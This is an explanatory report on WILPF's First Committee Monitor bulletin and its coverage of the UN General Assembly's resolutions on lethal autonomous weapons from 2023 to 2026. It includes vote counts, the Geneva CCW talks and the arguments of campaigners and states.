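# First Committee Monitor: WILPF's bulletin on UN disarmament debates and its coverage of autonomous weapons

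## What the Monitor is and how an issue is put together

The *First Committee Monitor* is a bulletin on disarmament diplomacy at the United Nations. Reaching Critical Will (RCW), the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), publishes it weekly each October and early November, while the General Assembly's First Committee meets in New York. Each issue opens with an editorial, followed by short reports, mostly one per type of weapon, on what governments said in the committee that week. Since 2023 the reports have covered a series of resolutions on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action. RCW reports on this debate while also campaigning for a treaty against these weapons.

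### The committee and its calendar

After two weeks of speeches by national leaders each September, the General Assembly splits into six committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and every UN member state has a seat in it. Delegates debate draft resolutions, vote on them and recommend the ones they approve to the full General Assembly. The Assembly then holds its own vote, called the plenary vote. The two counts usually differ, so a voting figure is hard to interpret without knowing which vote it came from.

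A session lasts about five weeks. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), the committee decided at its first meeting that year to work in three phases. The first is a general debate, in which delegations can speak on any disarmament subject. A delegation that objects to another's remarks can reply briefly under its right of reply. Non-governmental organisations also speak. In October 2025, one speaker addressed the committee about armed drones on behalf of 19 of them, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

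Thematic debates follow, on subjects such as outer space, regional disarmament and the UN's own disarmament bodies, and then the committee votes. Before or after each vote, a delegation may give an explanation of vote, a short statement of its reasons. An explanation can concern a single paragraph, because states can ask for separate votes on paragraphs they dislike. A government may therefore oppose one paragraph and still support the resolution. In another United Nations transcript, from the last days of the 2025 session, New Zealand's delegate announces an abstention on two paragraphs of a draft, one in the preamble and one in the operative part.

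A General Assembly resolution does not oblige states to do anything, unlike a legally binding instrument, which is a treaty or protocol that commits the states that join it. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee*, an introduction on the programme's website, gives reasons why resolutions still matter. They can set standards of behaviour that later become legal norms, and a text adopted by consensus can show where treaty negotiations may succeed. Votes also show each government's position. This last point is the easiest to accept. It is much harder to show how far a non-binding text changes what states do, and the introduction gives no example of one that did.

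Talks on autonomous weapons have run longer in Geneva, where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed the subject for over a decade, including in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The talks were continuing in 2026, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists autonomous weapons among the subjects that had kept states busy in the two months to late October. The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a text, whereas the First Committee can pass one by majority. The First Committee also includes countries that are not party to the CCW, such as Haiti, Kiribati and Vanuatu in 2023.

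### The publishers

WILPF is an international women's peace organisation founded in 1915. It is feminist and antimilitarist. Its members hold that the more a society arms, the more violence and injustice it is likely to see, and that a peace process is deficient if women had no part in designing it. WILPF has long supported nuclear disarmament. In a statement for the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, WILPF (2026) told governments that they have a responsibility to deliver a world without nuclear weapons.

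RCW has reported from the First Committee since 2002. Just before the 2025 session, Acheson (2025) wrote in *The First Committee Must Act for Disarmament Now* that RCW staff also lobby delegates, coordinate the statements that non-governmental organisations make to the committee, and archive documents. RCW sometimes drafts statements itself, such as the *Civil Society Statement on Gender, Intersectionality, and Disarmament* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025), which WILPF delivered to the committee on behalf of 23 organisations.

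Ray Acheson, who directs the programme, writes the Monitor's editorials. RCW does not present them as neutral commentary. Its review of the year, *December 2025 E-News* (2025), lists the editorials alongside advocacy with diplomats as places where staff had called for an end to arms transfers to Israel.

### Issues, volumes and formats

Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2025) had six issues, published on 6, 11, 18 and 25 October and 1 and 9 November. *First Committee Monitor* (2024) also had six, published from 4 October to 9 November. The first issue of each volume is a preview. In 2024 it came out three days before the session opened, and Acheson's (2024) editorial in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 1* looked back at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September. Later issues come out at the weekend, usually on Saturday, and cover the week just past.

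On 1 November, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* (Acheson, 2025) reported that the committee had finished its thematic debates and begun acting on resolutions that week. The committee completed its work on 6 November, according to *UNGA First Committee concludes its 80th session* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). Reports of the 2025 votes therefore belong in Nos. 5 and 6, while the four earlier issues are the place to look for speeches and news of drafts.

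Each year has its own volume number: Vol. 21 is 2023, Vol. 22 is 2024 and Vol. 23 is 2025. Counting back puts Vol. 1 in 2003, a year after RCW began reporting from the committee. A Vol. 24 in 2026 is likely but unconfirmed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had announced a session for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with Lok Bahadur Thapa of Nepal in the chair. RCW was also still producing conference bulletins earlier that year, including *NPT News in Review* (2026), which covers meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a similar way. Readers who need coverage of the 2026 session can check RCW's website for the new volume.

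Every issue is published as a web page and a PDF. The web page has Acheson's editorial and a link to download the PDF, which contains the editorial and all the reports. Someone who reads only the web page can therefore miss the chapter on autonomous weapons. Both versions are free, and readers can follow the bulletin through RCW's mailing list.

### One issue taken apart: 14 October 2023

Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023), Vol. 21, No. 3, for example, covers the second week of the session, when the general debate was ending and Austria had just tabled the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The contents list has 18 entries. The editorial comes first, followed by eleven chapters on types of weapon or, for cyber and outer space, fields of conflict. Five more chapters cover the arms trade, the environment, socioeconomic justice, gender, and youth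 and education. The issue closes with an open letter about a proposed fourth special session of the General Assembly on disarmament (SSOD IV).

| What a reader wants | Where to look | In the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| RCW's own politics and demands | Editorial | pp. 1–8, on Israel and Gaza |
| Which states spoke about a weapon, and what they said | The chapter on that weapon | pp. 16–17 for autonomous weapons |
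| What is new in a draft, and how states voted on it before | Notes on resolutions inside a chapter | p. 13, on three nuclear drafts |
| What campaigners want governments to do next | The closing paragraphs of a chapter | p. 21, on explosive weapons in towns and cities |

Acheson's editorial, "We Must End Violence to End Violence", takes up roughly a fifth of the issue and is about the Hamas attack of 7 October, a week earlier, and Israel's bombardment of Gaza. Acheson calls the killing of Israeli civilians a war crime, accuses Israel of war crimes and apartheid, and finishes with ten demands on UN members in general and five on First Committee delegations. The demands include an arms embargo on Israel. Acheson also reports on the debate, quoting at length from the exchanges between Israeli and Palestinian delegates in their rights of reply, but uses the quotations to support an argument.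 The editorial doesn't mention autonomous weapons, although it appeared in the same week as Austria's draft.

The chapters are drier and much shorter, most of them one or two pages. They usually sort the week's speeches by theme and, under each theme, list the countries that took a given position, with short quotations from some. Laura Varella of RCW wrote the longest weapons chapter, five pages on nuclear weapons, and warned at the top that it was an overview and "not a comprehensive accounting of all positions on every issue". The same caution applies to the other chapters. If a country is missing from a list, it may have said nothing on the subject, or the author may have left it out.

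RCW staff wrote only three of the first twelve entries: the editorial and the chapters on nuclear and chemical weapons. Outside specialists wrote the other nine. For example, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London covered biological weapons, and two authors from the peace organisation PAX covered armed drones. The chapter on autonomous weapons is by Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. Specialists can tell when a government has shifted its position or spoken on a topic for the first time, which a general reporter would probably miss.

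The contributors are also participants. Jessica West of the Canadian group Project Ploughshares wrote the chapter on outer space, which reported in the third person on a joint statement that West herself had delivered to the committee that week. In the chapter on cyber, Paul Meyer of ICT4Peace judged a joint statement from nine non-governmental organisations the most powerful of the week. Katherine Young of the International Network on Explosive Weapons listed her network's recommendations to governments. Connolly's last paragraph moves from reporting to an appeal written as "we". A chapter can therefore change from record to advocacy between paragraphs without a heading to mark the change, though this does not make its accounts of government speeches wrong.

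The contents of an issue vary from week to week. The issue of 2 November 2024, which included Bolton's (2024) *Side Event Report* on a meeting about disability and diplomacy, had only 14 entries. It had no chapters on chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyber, drones or landmines. The chapter on nuclear weapons had grown to twelve pages, while the one on autonomous weapons was still two pages long.

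### Drafts that come back every year

Varella's chapter in the 2023 sample issue ends with notes on the nuclear drafts that states had submitted so far. Under each draft's number, which begins with L, Varella explains what the text is for, what has changed since last year and, where it helps, how states voted, which saves readers a good deal of searching through UN documents. The note on L.1, about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, records that the committee used to adopt the text without a vote but had voted on it for the past five years, and that in 2022 Israel opposed it while the United States and Singapore abstained.

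The three drafts Varella described contained only technical updates, which fits a complaint Reaching Critical Will (RCW) makes about the whole committee. In its web introduction, RCW calls the First Committee a "resolution-generating machine" in which states table and vote on redundant texts year after year. It puts much of the blame on national capitals, whose instructions leave delegates little room to respond to one another. But three drafts are a small sample, and the first to arrive may well be the routine ones. That same autumn, Kiribati and Kazakhstan were bringing a new resolution on help for victims of nuclear use and testing, and Austria's draft on autonomous weapons was new too. The introduction may also be out of date, since it puts the General Assembly's output at 40 to 50 disarmament resolutions a year, and in 2025 a delegate from Cameroon spoke about a draft numbered L.54.

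### The Briefing Book and the archive

RCW publishes two other things that make the Monitor easier to use. One is a Briefing Book, which comes out before the session. *First Committee Briefing Book 2025*, edited by Acheson and Bjertén (2025), has short chapters on the state of play in each field, with recommendations to governments. Each chapter is written by an organisation or coalition that leads the work on that issue. The contributors overlap heavily with the Monitor's. Those listed in the 2024 edition (Reaching Critical Will, 2024) include Stop Killer Robots, PAX, Project Ploughshares and King's College London, all of which had authors in the Monitor's October 2023 issue. The Briefing Book is therefore the quickest way to find out what a Monitor contributor is likely to want before reading that contributor's report. The 2025 edition's recommendations to governments on autonomous weapons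 are to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibit systems that target people, and push for treaty negotiations.

The other is the archive, where RCW keeps a page for each year's session, such as *UN General Assembly First Committee 2025*, and posts the statements it can obtain, the draft resolutions and the voting results. Readers of the Monitor will often need the archive, because the links in the 2023 weapons chapters lead mostly to joint civil society statements and drafts, and hardly ever to the government speeches those chapters quote. Knowing the country and date helps when looking for a speech. For a draft, the L number and year are enough; the year is needed because the numbering restarts at L.1 every session.

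## Following the autonomous weapons resolutions, 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and two more in December 2024 and December 2025. Austria led all three. In them the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General, then a round of talks in New York, then faster work in Geneva, but it did not open treaty negotiations. The Monitor follows the texts while the First Committee is sitting, but its last issue of the year comes out in early November, weeks before the plenary vote, so it does not include the final count.

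The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | Draft | Committee vote | Plenary vote | Resolution | Voted no in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | L.56 | 164-5-8 (1 November) | 152-4-11 (22 December) | 78/241 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | L.77 | 161-3-13 (5 November) | 166-3-15 (2 December) | 79/62 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
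| 2025 | L.41 | 156-5-8 (6 November) | 164-6-7 (1 December) | 80/57 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | unconfirmed | 163 in favour (by 30 October) | usually in December | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

### 2023: Austria asks for a report

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2023) traced the pressure for new law to a joint statement that 70 states made in the First Committee in 2022.

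Austria's draft, L.56, was cautious by comparison. It would have the Secretary-General collect views from governments, international organisations and civil society on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical aspects of autonomous weapons, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The draft also put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, which guaranteed another debate whatever the Secretary-General reported.

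The committee voted on 1 November, so any report of the vote in the Monitor should be in the following weekend's issue. The UN's press release, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), is quicker to find. It leads with a warning from Egypt that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people.

In the verbatim record published by the UN General Assembly, one delegate objects that the draft resolution is "one-sidedly and unjustifiably focused" on the risks of autonomous weapons, and wants the work to continue in the CCW's expert group. Seventeen delegations explained their votes. The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs before it voted on the whole draft, and no paragraph drew more than five votes against.

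### Why the two counts don't match

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023) gives the committee result as 164 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The plenary result was 152-4-11, so the resolution appears to have lost twelve supporters in seven weeks.

L.56 probably lost few or no supporters between the committee and the plenary. In the committee 177 states voted, but only 167 did in the plenary, and these totals include abstentions but not absent states. The other results on the same page also point to attendance. Nearly every text that went to a vote in both places that year kept or increased its yes votes in the plenary. Only five lost more than one, and each of those had between nine and eleven fewer states voting. Apart from L.56, they concerned cybersecurity, outer space, the verification of nuclear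 disarmament and help for victims of nuclear weapons. It is hard to think of a political reason for support to fall on all five at once. Low attendance would explain it, since the Assembly voted on L.56 three days before Christmas.

The apparent trend in yes votes depends on which counts are compared. Between 2023 and 2024, yes votes fell from 164 to 161 in committee but rose from 152 to 166 in plenary. Mixing the two counts by comparing the 2023 committee vote with the 2024 plenary vote gives a gain of two.

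Comparing votes of the same kind removes the worst of this problem, but attendance still varies from year to year. Percentages are steadier. In all six votes from 2023 to 2025, 90 to 93 per cent of the states that took part voted yes, so there is little reason to write that support is growing or collapsing.

### 2024: talks in New York

The report the Assembly had requested came out in August 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.

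Austria's next draft, L.77, called for the Assembly to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in 2025, open to all UN members and observer states and to international and regional organisations. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) presented these as the first talks on the subject to include all states, which mattered most to countries outside the CCW.

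The committee approved L.77 on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Monitor's 2 November issue appeared before the vote, so the 9 November issue is the one to consult for the result.

In the plenary on 2 December the yes votes rose to 166. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, names Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada as the countries behind the rise. The increase could have happened without any government changing its position, because more states voted in December than in November, the reverse of the year before.

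Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, attended the consultations in May 2025. That was a respectable turnout for informal talks, but 128 states took part in the CCW's meetings in Geneva in 2026, so opening the talks to every state did not by itself produce a bigger meeting.

### 2025: back to Geneva, and a new American vote

Austria and 20 other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Switzerland, sponsored the 2025 draft, L.41, which the UN issued on 14 October under the title *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025). Ten more had joined by the committee vote. None of the 31 sponsors has nuclear weapons. Two of them, Kiribati and Vanuatu, were outside the CCW in 2023, though the draft was mainly about what CCW parties should do next.

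In L.41 the Assembly called on those parties to work towards completing a "set of elements for an instrument", meaning the building blocks of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". It also noted, but did not join, the Secretary-General's calls for a binding two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" in New York but set no date or format for them.

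Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect a majority's wish to start negotiations urgently, and described the resolution as a modest attempt to support the Geneva talks without prejudging them. The latter description is fair, but it is harder to establish from the votes that a majority wanted to negotiate at once, since a government could vote for L.41 without committing itself to a treaty.

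The committee approved the draft on 6 November, the last day of its session, by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as resolution 80/57, also titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025). United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the six opponents in the table above. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. India, which had voted no in 2023, is on neither list, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

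The United States had voted yes in 2023 and 2024. Its move to no followed a change of administration in January 2025 and was part of a much wider change in how American delegates behaved in the committee. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the states that requested each vote. In 2025 the United States, alone or with one other country, requested votes on seven texts that the committee had adopted without a vote in 2023. They included the resolutions on youth and environmental norms and the routine annual report of the UN's Disarmament Commission. The United States was therefore objecting to much more than autonomous weapons, and its vote on L.41 was not purely a judgement on that resolution's wording.

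The United States, Iran and Russia also requested votes on L.41 or parts of it, and the committee again voted separately on eleven paragraphs. The third operative paragraph had the most opposition, passing by 135-5-13. Fewer states voted on that paragraph than on the resolution as a whole, so a surprisingly low figure may be the vote on a single paragraph.

The Monitor's editorials that autumn mostly dealt with broader issues than the drafting of L.41. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, began with a complaint shared by most delegations, that governments waste money on weapons while people go without. A week later, on 1 November, five days before the vote on L.41, "Tech Won't Save Us—Only Justice Can" discussed artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space. Acheson reported that most states were pleading for an end to the wars already being fought with existing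 weapons. This is useful evidence of the mood among delegations, though Acheson shares that mood.

In its summary of the session on 9 November, the day of the last issue, Reaching Critical Will blamed the most militarised states for an extreme threat to multilateralism and credited most governments with using the committee to demand disarmament. The vote on L.41 fits that account reasonably well, since the opponents included Russia and the United States, two of the largest military powers. But China only abstained, and Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained in the plenary.

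### Two other resolutions on military AI

Two more drafts from 2025 are easy to confuse with L.41. One dealt with AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, and in it the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It had the same number, L.56, as Austria's 2023 draft on autonomous weapons, so a search for "L.56" without a year may well turn up the wrong resolution.

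This text divided governments far more than the autonomous weapons resolutions did. The committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the plenary by 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia, the United States, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea voted no in the plenary.

The other, L.46, covered AI in the military domain generally and passed by 163-5-5 in committee and 167-5-5 in the plenary. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who introduced it said the main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Those exchanges are separate from the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, which are also held in Geneva.

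### 2026: the Geneva talks produce a text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had been working since 2024 under a mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had grown to more than 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

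The experts' last session under that mandate was due to run from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On Saturday 5 September, 128 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text is non-binding. It was still a real result, because the body works by consensus and Russia or the United States could have blocked it.

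The First Committee took up autonomous weapons again in New York in October, during the General Assembly's 81st session. The ICRC addressed the committee on 14 October in its *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026). By 30 October, Stop Killer Robots had published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The figure almost certainly comes from a new committee vote, because no earlier vote on these resolutions produced 163 in favour and the publication date falls within the session.

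The right comparison is with the previous committee vote, which had 156 yes votes, so the gain is seven. That could reflect new support or just better attendance, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of yes votes alone. Readers can look for the draft's number, sponsors and full count in RCW's archive and the UN's records. The plenary voted on the earlier resolutions between 1 and 22 December, so the final count for 2026 should also come in December.

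### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties then met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November, to decide what should follow the experts' text. In a video message, the Secretary-General urged them to work towards a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign has a stake in that number, but news reports gave similar figures. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put support at around 100 and named Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of binding measures.

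The 128 participating states reached agreement only after a night of negotiation. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, announced that they would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The states left open whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States.

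The most detailed account of the conference is the personal view of Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). According to Rauf, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They did not use the word "negotiate", and they dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions because Russia insisted. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally.

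The Secretary-General's hope of a treaty by 2026 has failed, but "dead end" in Deen's headline goes too far. The new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the earlier one covered only its elements. Decisions still require consensus, however, so one government can stop the work in 2028.

The outcome only partly matches what the Assembly had requested in L.41 a year earlier. The experts agreed on a text, as the Assembly had wanted, but the negotiations that were supposed to follow became a process that governments could avoid calling negotiations. It is difficult to know how much the resolution influenced either result, because the experts already had a mandate that ended in 2026 and would have faced the same deadline without it.

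A yes vote in New York is a poor guide to whether a government will back a treaty. In December 2025, 164 states voted for L.41. Eleven months later, about 100 backed a binding instrument at the review conference in Geneva. Part of the gap exists because some countries that vote in the Assembly are not in the CCW. But 128 states took part in the conference, so more than a fifth of the participants were not among the supporters.

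Some governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons may eventually try to negotiate one outside the CCW. Rauf pointed to the "Oslo Process", in which a group of governments left the CCW and negotiated a ban on cluster munitions among themselves, completing it in 2008. In Rauf's view, whether anyone tries the same for autonomous weapons will depend on how much the Geneva talks achieve by 2028 and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to move the negotiations.

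## The case the Monitor argues, and the replies to it

The governments in Geneva disagreed about whether to write binding rules for autonomous weapons. In the editorials, Acheson goes further and questions whether armies should have AI at all. Acheson makes this case most fully in two of them, "Genocide, Nuclear War, and AI Weapons Aren't Normal", from October 2024, and "Tech Won't Save Us—Only Justice Can", from November 2025. Both have only a few paragraphs on AI, among longer passages on Gaza, nuclear weapons and other wars.

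### Why Acheson rejects "responsible" military AI

In the 2025 editorial, Acheson criticises governments that propose to put AI into weapons and military systems "responsibly", keeping the benefits while reducing the risk of misuse. Acheson replies that the risks "are inherent to the technology", so even careful users face them. Developers build bias into algorithms, sometimes without meaning to. AI systems hallucinate, presenting false information as fact, and they use more energy than entire cities. Acheson writes that where armies have used AI in operations, it has aided genocide and war crimes.

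These examples don't all support the word "inherent". Bias and error do come with the systems, but a government that favours safeguards could cite a war crime committed with AI as a reason for them. Hallucination is mainly a fault of generative models such as chatbots. According to one view recorded in the Secretary-General's 2024 report to the UN General Assembly, some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The editorial is about military AI in general and covers autonomous weapons only in part.

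A year earlier, Acheson (2024), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 2*, had disputed the claim that machines could spare civilians by picking out military targets more precisely. Acheson quoted Mexico's reply that this only "reaffirms the vision of a more efficient militarization", and added that no weapon can make war safer for civilians because weapons only make war more likely. This is a better argument than the list of technical faults because better engineering wouldn't answer it, since governments might use an accurate weapon more often. It is also harder to prove. The examples that follow in the editorial, such as the rise in NATO spending after Russia invaded Ukraine, mostly show war leading to more weapons rather than the reverse.

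WILPF gave a fuller version of this argument in its own submission to the Secretary-General's report. It argued that a weapon that keeps its user's soldiers out of danger seems less risky to use, so commanders will send it on missions they would otherwise have ruled out. WILPF cites armed drones, which it believes have already had this effect. The danger then falls on people, mostly in poorer countries, who may not detect an attack coming and have no comparable weapons to fight back with.

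### The beliefs behind the argument

WILPF has long objected to new weapons as such. Its 2014 position paper, *Fully Autonomous Weapons*, traces the objection to the organisation's founding in 1915, when women met to protest against slaughter by the advanced technologies of the day. The paper's examples are tanks, machine guns and chemical weapons, although tanks were not used in battle until 1916.

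WILPF (2021) made the moral part of the case in a guide for its members. It argued that decisions to use force belong with humans because humans have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply general principles and past experience to a particular situation. More data would not give a machine this ability. Although human soldiers also commit massacres, some refuse, whereas a machine programmed to carry one out would do so without hesitating or challenging the order.

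WILPF also makes a feminist argument, that a "gendered culture of violent masculinities" surrounds the development of these weapons and is likely to carry over into the technology. The 2024 submission gives the example that armed forces often count men of a certain age as militants solely because of their sex and age. A weapon that selects people by such characteristics would apply that assumption in every attack. WILPF calls this gender-based violence against men. It cites reports that the only human check on the target lists from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, was to confirm that the targets were men.

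WILPF also answers people who say that robots would be better than soldiers because they will not rape. It replies that states and armed groups order sexual violence and could program a machine to commit it. This reply does not address rape that soldiers commit without orders.

Acheson also argues that ideas about masculinity affect who is listened to at the UN. In the 2024 editorial, Acheson writes that nuclear-armed states dismiss supporters of a nuclear ban as "emotional" and present deterrence as a hard choice for "real men". The editorial's answer to the problems before the committee is "no more weapons, no more war".

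### A ban on all autonomous weapons or on some

The campaign's proposal is much narrower and would let armies keep some autonomous weapons. In a statement to the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots (2025) called for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" them. The coalition wants to ban systems that people cannot meaningfully control and systems that target people, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC (2026) proposed something similar in a working paper for the experts' last session. It would ban systems designed or used to target humans directly and restrict others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radar stations. That would rule out attacking a house, even if troops firing from it had made it a lawful target.

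WILPF's 2024 submission recommends a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of autonomous weapons, with no second tier of weapons that would be regulated instead. It calls for technology companies to pledge not to build autonomous weapons, and for banks and pension funds to pledge not to invest in them. It also recommends stopping armies and police from using AI-enabled technologies more generally, and closes with a call to "dismantle the structures of state violence as a whole".

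RCW's documents contain both positions. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page of resources for that year's talks, still lists the 2024 submission. But Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, urged states to negotiate an instrument "prohibiting and regulating" these weapons, which is the campaign's formula. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*, WILPF is a founding member of the campaign and RCW sits on its steering committee.

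Some of the difference comes from definitions. Reaching Critical Will's *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* describes killer robots as weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban those. The ICRC's definition is broader, covering any weapon that picks its own targets once activated. A ban on everything in that category could include missile defences, which armies had used for decades without legal controversy. Several states told the Secretary-General that they did not regard these as autonomous weapons. WILPF's submission doesn't specify which definition it uses. In the same volume, WILPF's Zimbabwe section joined two other organisations in supporting the two-tier approach.

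Most likely, RCW works for the two-tier treaty because states might agree to it, but wants disarmament far beyond it. A reader who takes the editorials as the campaign's programme will overestimate what the campaign is asking governments to sign. The wider position also carries a political risk. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) criticises a "ban or bust" discourse, in which a narrow idea of success can hide points on which states already agree.

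### What Russia, the United States and the "responsible" users want

Russia has made the most complete case against new rules. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explains its vote against that year's resolution. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can be much more effective than human operators and make errors less likely. It also argues that international law already applies to them in full and does not need adapting, and that ethical principles and human rights law are not enough by themselves to justify banning a type of weapon. A year earlier, Russia's delegate told the committee that presentations to the Group of Governmental Experts had shown how useful these weapons were in defence, in fighting terrorism and against mines, according to the verbatim record in the United Nations' *First Committee, 28th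 meeting* (2023).

The editorials don't adequately answer the claim about errors. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and Acheson's examples of faulty AI don't show that machines would do so more often. Russia offered no figures on error rates either.

The best evidence on reliability in RCW's coverage comes from a company that sells AI. Anthropic's terms forbid the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When the US government pressed the company to change those terms in early 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. Varella reports that the government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The warning is hard to dismiss because it hurt the company's relationship with a major customer. But Amodei was describing the systems of the time, and "not reliable enough"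 is a weaker claim than Acheson's "inherent".

The United States changed its argument along with its vote. In 2023, when it still voted yes, it said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain, it had proposed draft articles on how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how to implement it. Its delegate said states had to do that work before they could responsibly negotiate anything binding. By 2025, in remarks that Acheson quotes, the United States was calling UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive". It rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI" and insisted on national sovereignty.

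Acheson responds by condemning Russia and the United States together for ignoring legal and ethical concerns. The editorial has no specific answer to the sovereignty objection, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a government can protect its sovereignty by staying out. The American objection would be stronger against a world AI regulator, which neither Stop Killer Robots nor the ICRC is proposing. American diplomats were less hostile in Geneva than this language suggests, and in March 2026 they were still offering wording for the experts' text.

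Other governments want the military benefits of AI, with safeguards. States suggested measures to the Secretary-General that include legal reviews, testing, operator training and controls that people can readily understand. Their main attraction is that a government can adopt them at once, without waiting for its rivals to agree to a treaty. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that UN members held informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026 to address both risks and opportunities. Mexico had asked the First Committee to avoid this kind of talk about benefits.

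Acheson treats such safeguards as an evasion, but campaigners want many of the same ones. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that some observers at the January 2026 consultation complained that the draft text only recommends legal reviews, testing and training, and asked for these to be mandatory. Their objection to "responsible use" is therefore largely that it would be voluntary.

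### Whether existing law is enough

Both camps accept that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, covers autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether general rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, give enough guidance on a machine that picks its own targets. At the March 2026 session the ICRC said the text should clarify how the rules apply and add specific measures for these weapons. Some delegations objected that terms such as "human control" don't appear in IHL. Pakistan replied that states should judge safeguards by whether they meet present-day challenges, not by whether older treaties use the same words. Pakistan's argument was stronger, because no treaty could add anything to the law if states could only adopt rules that were already in it.

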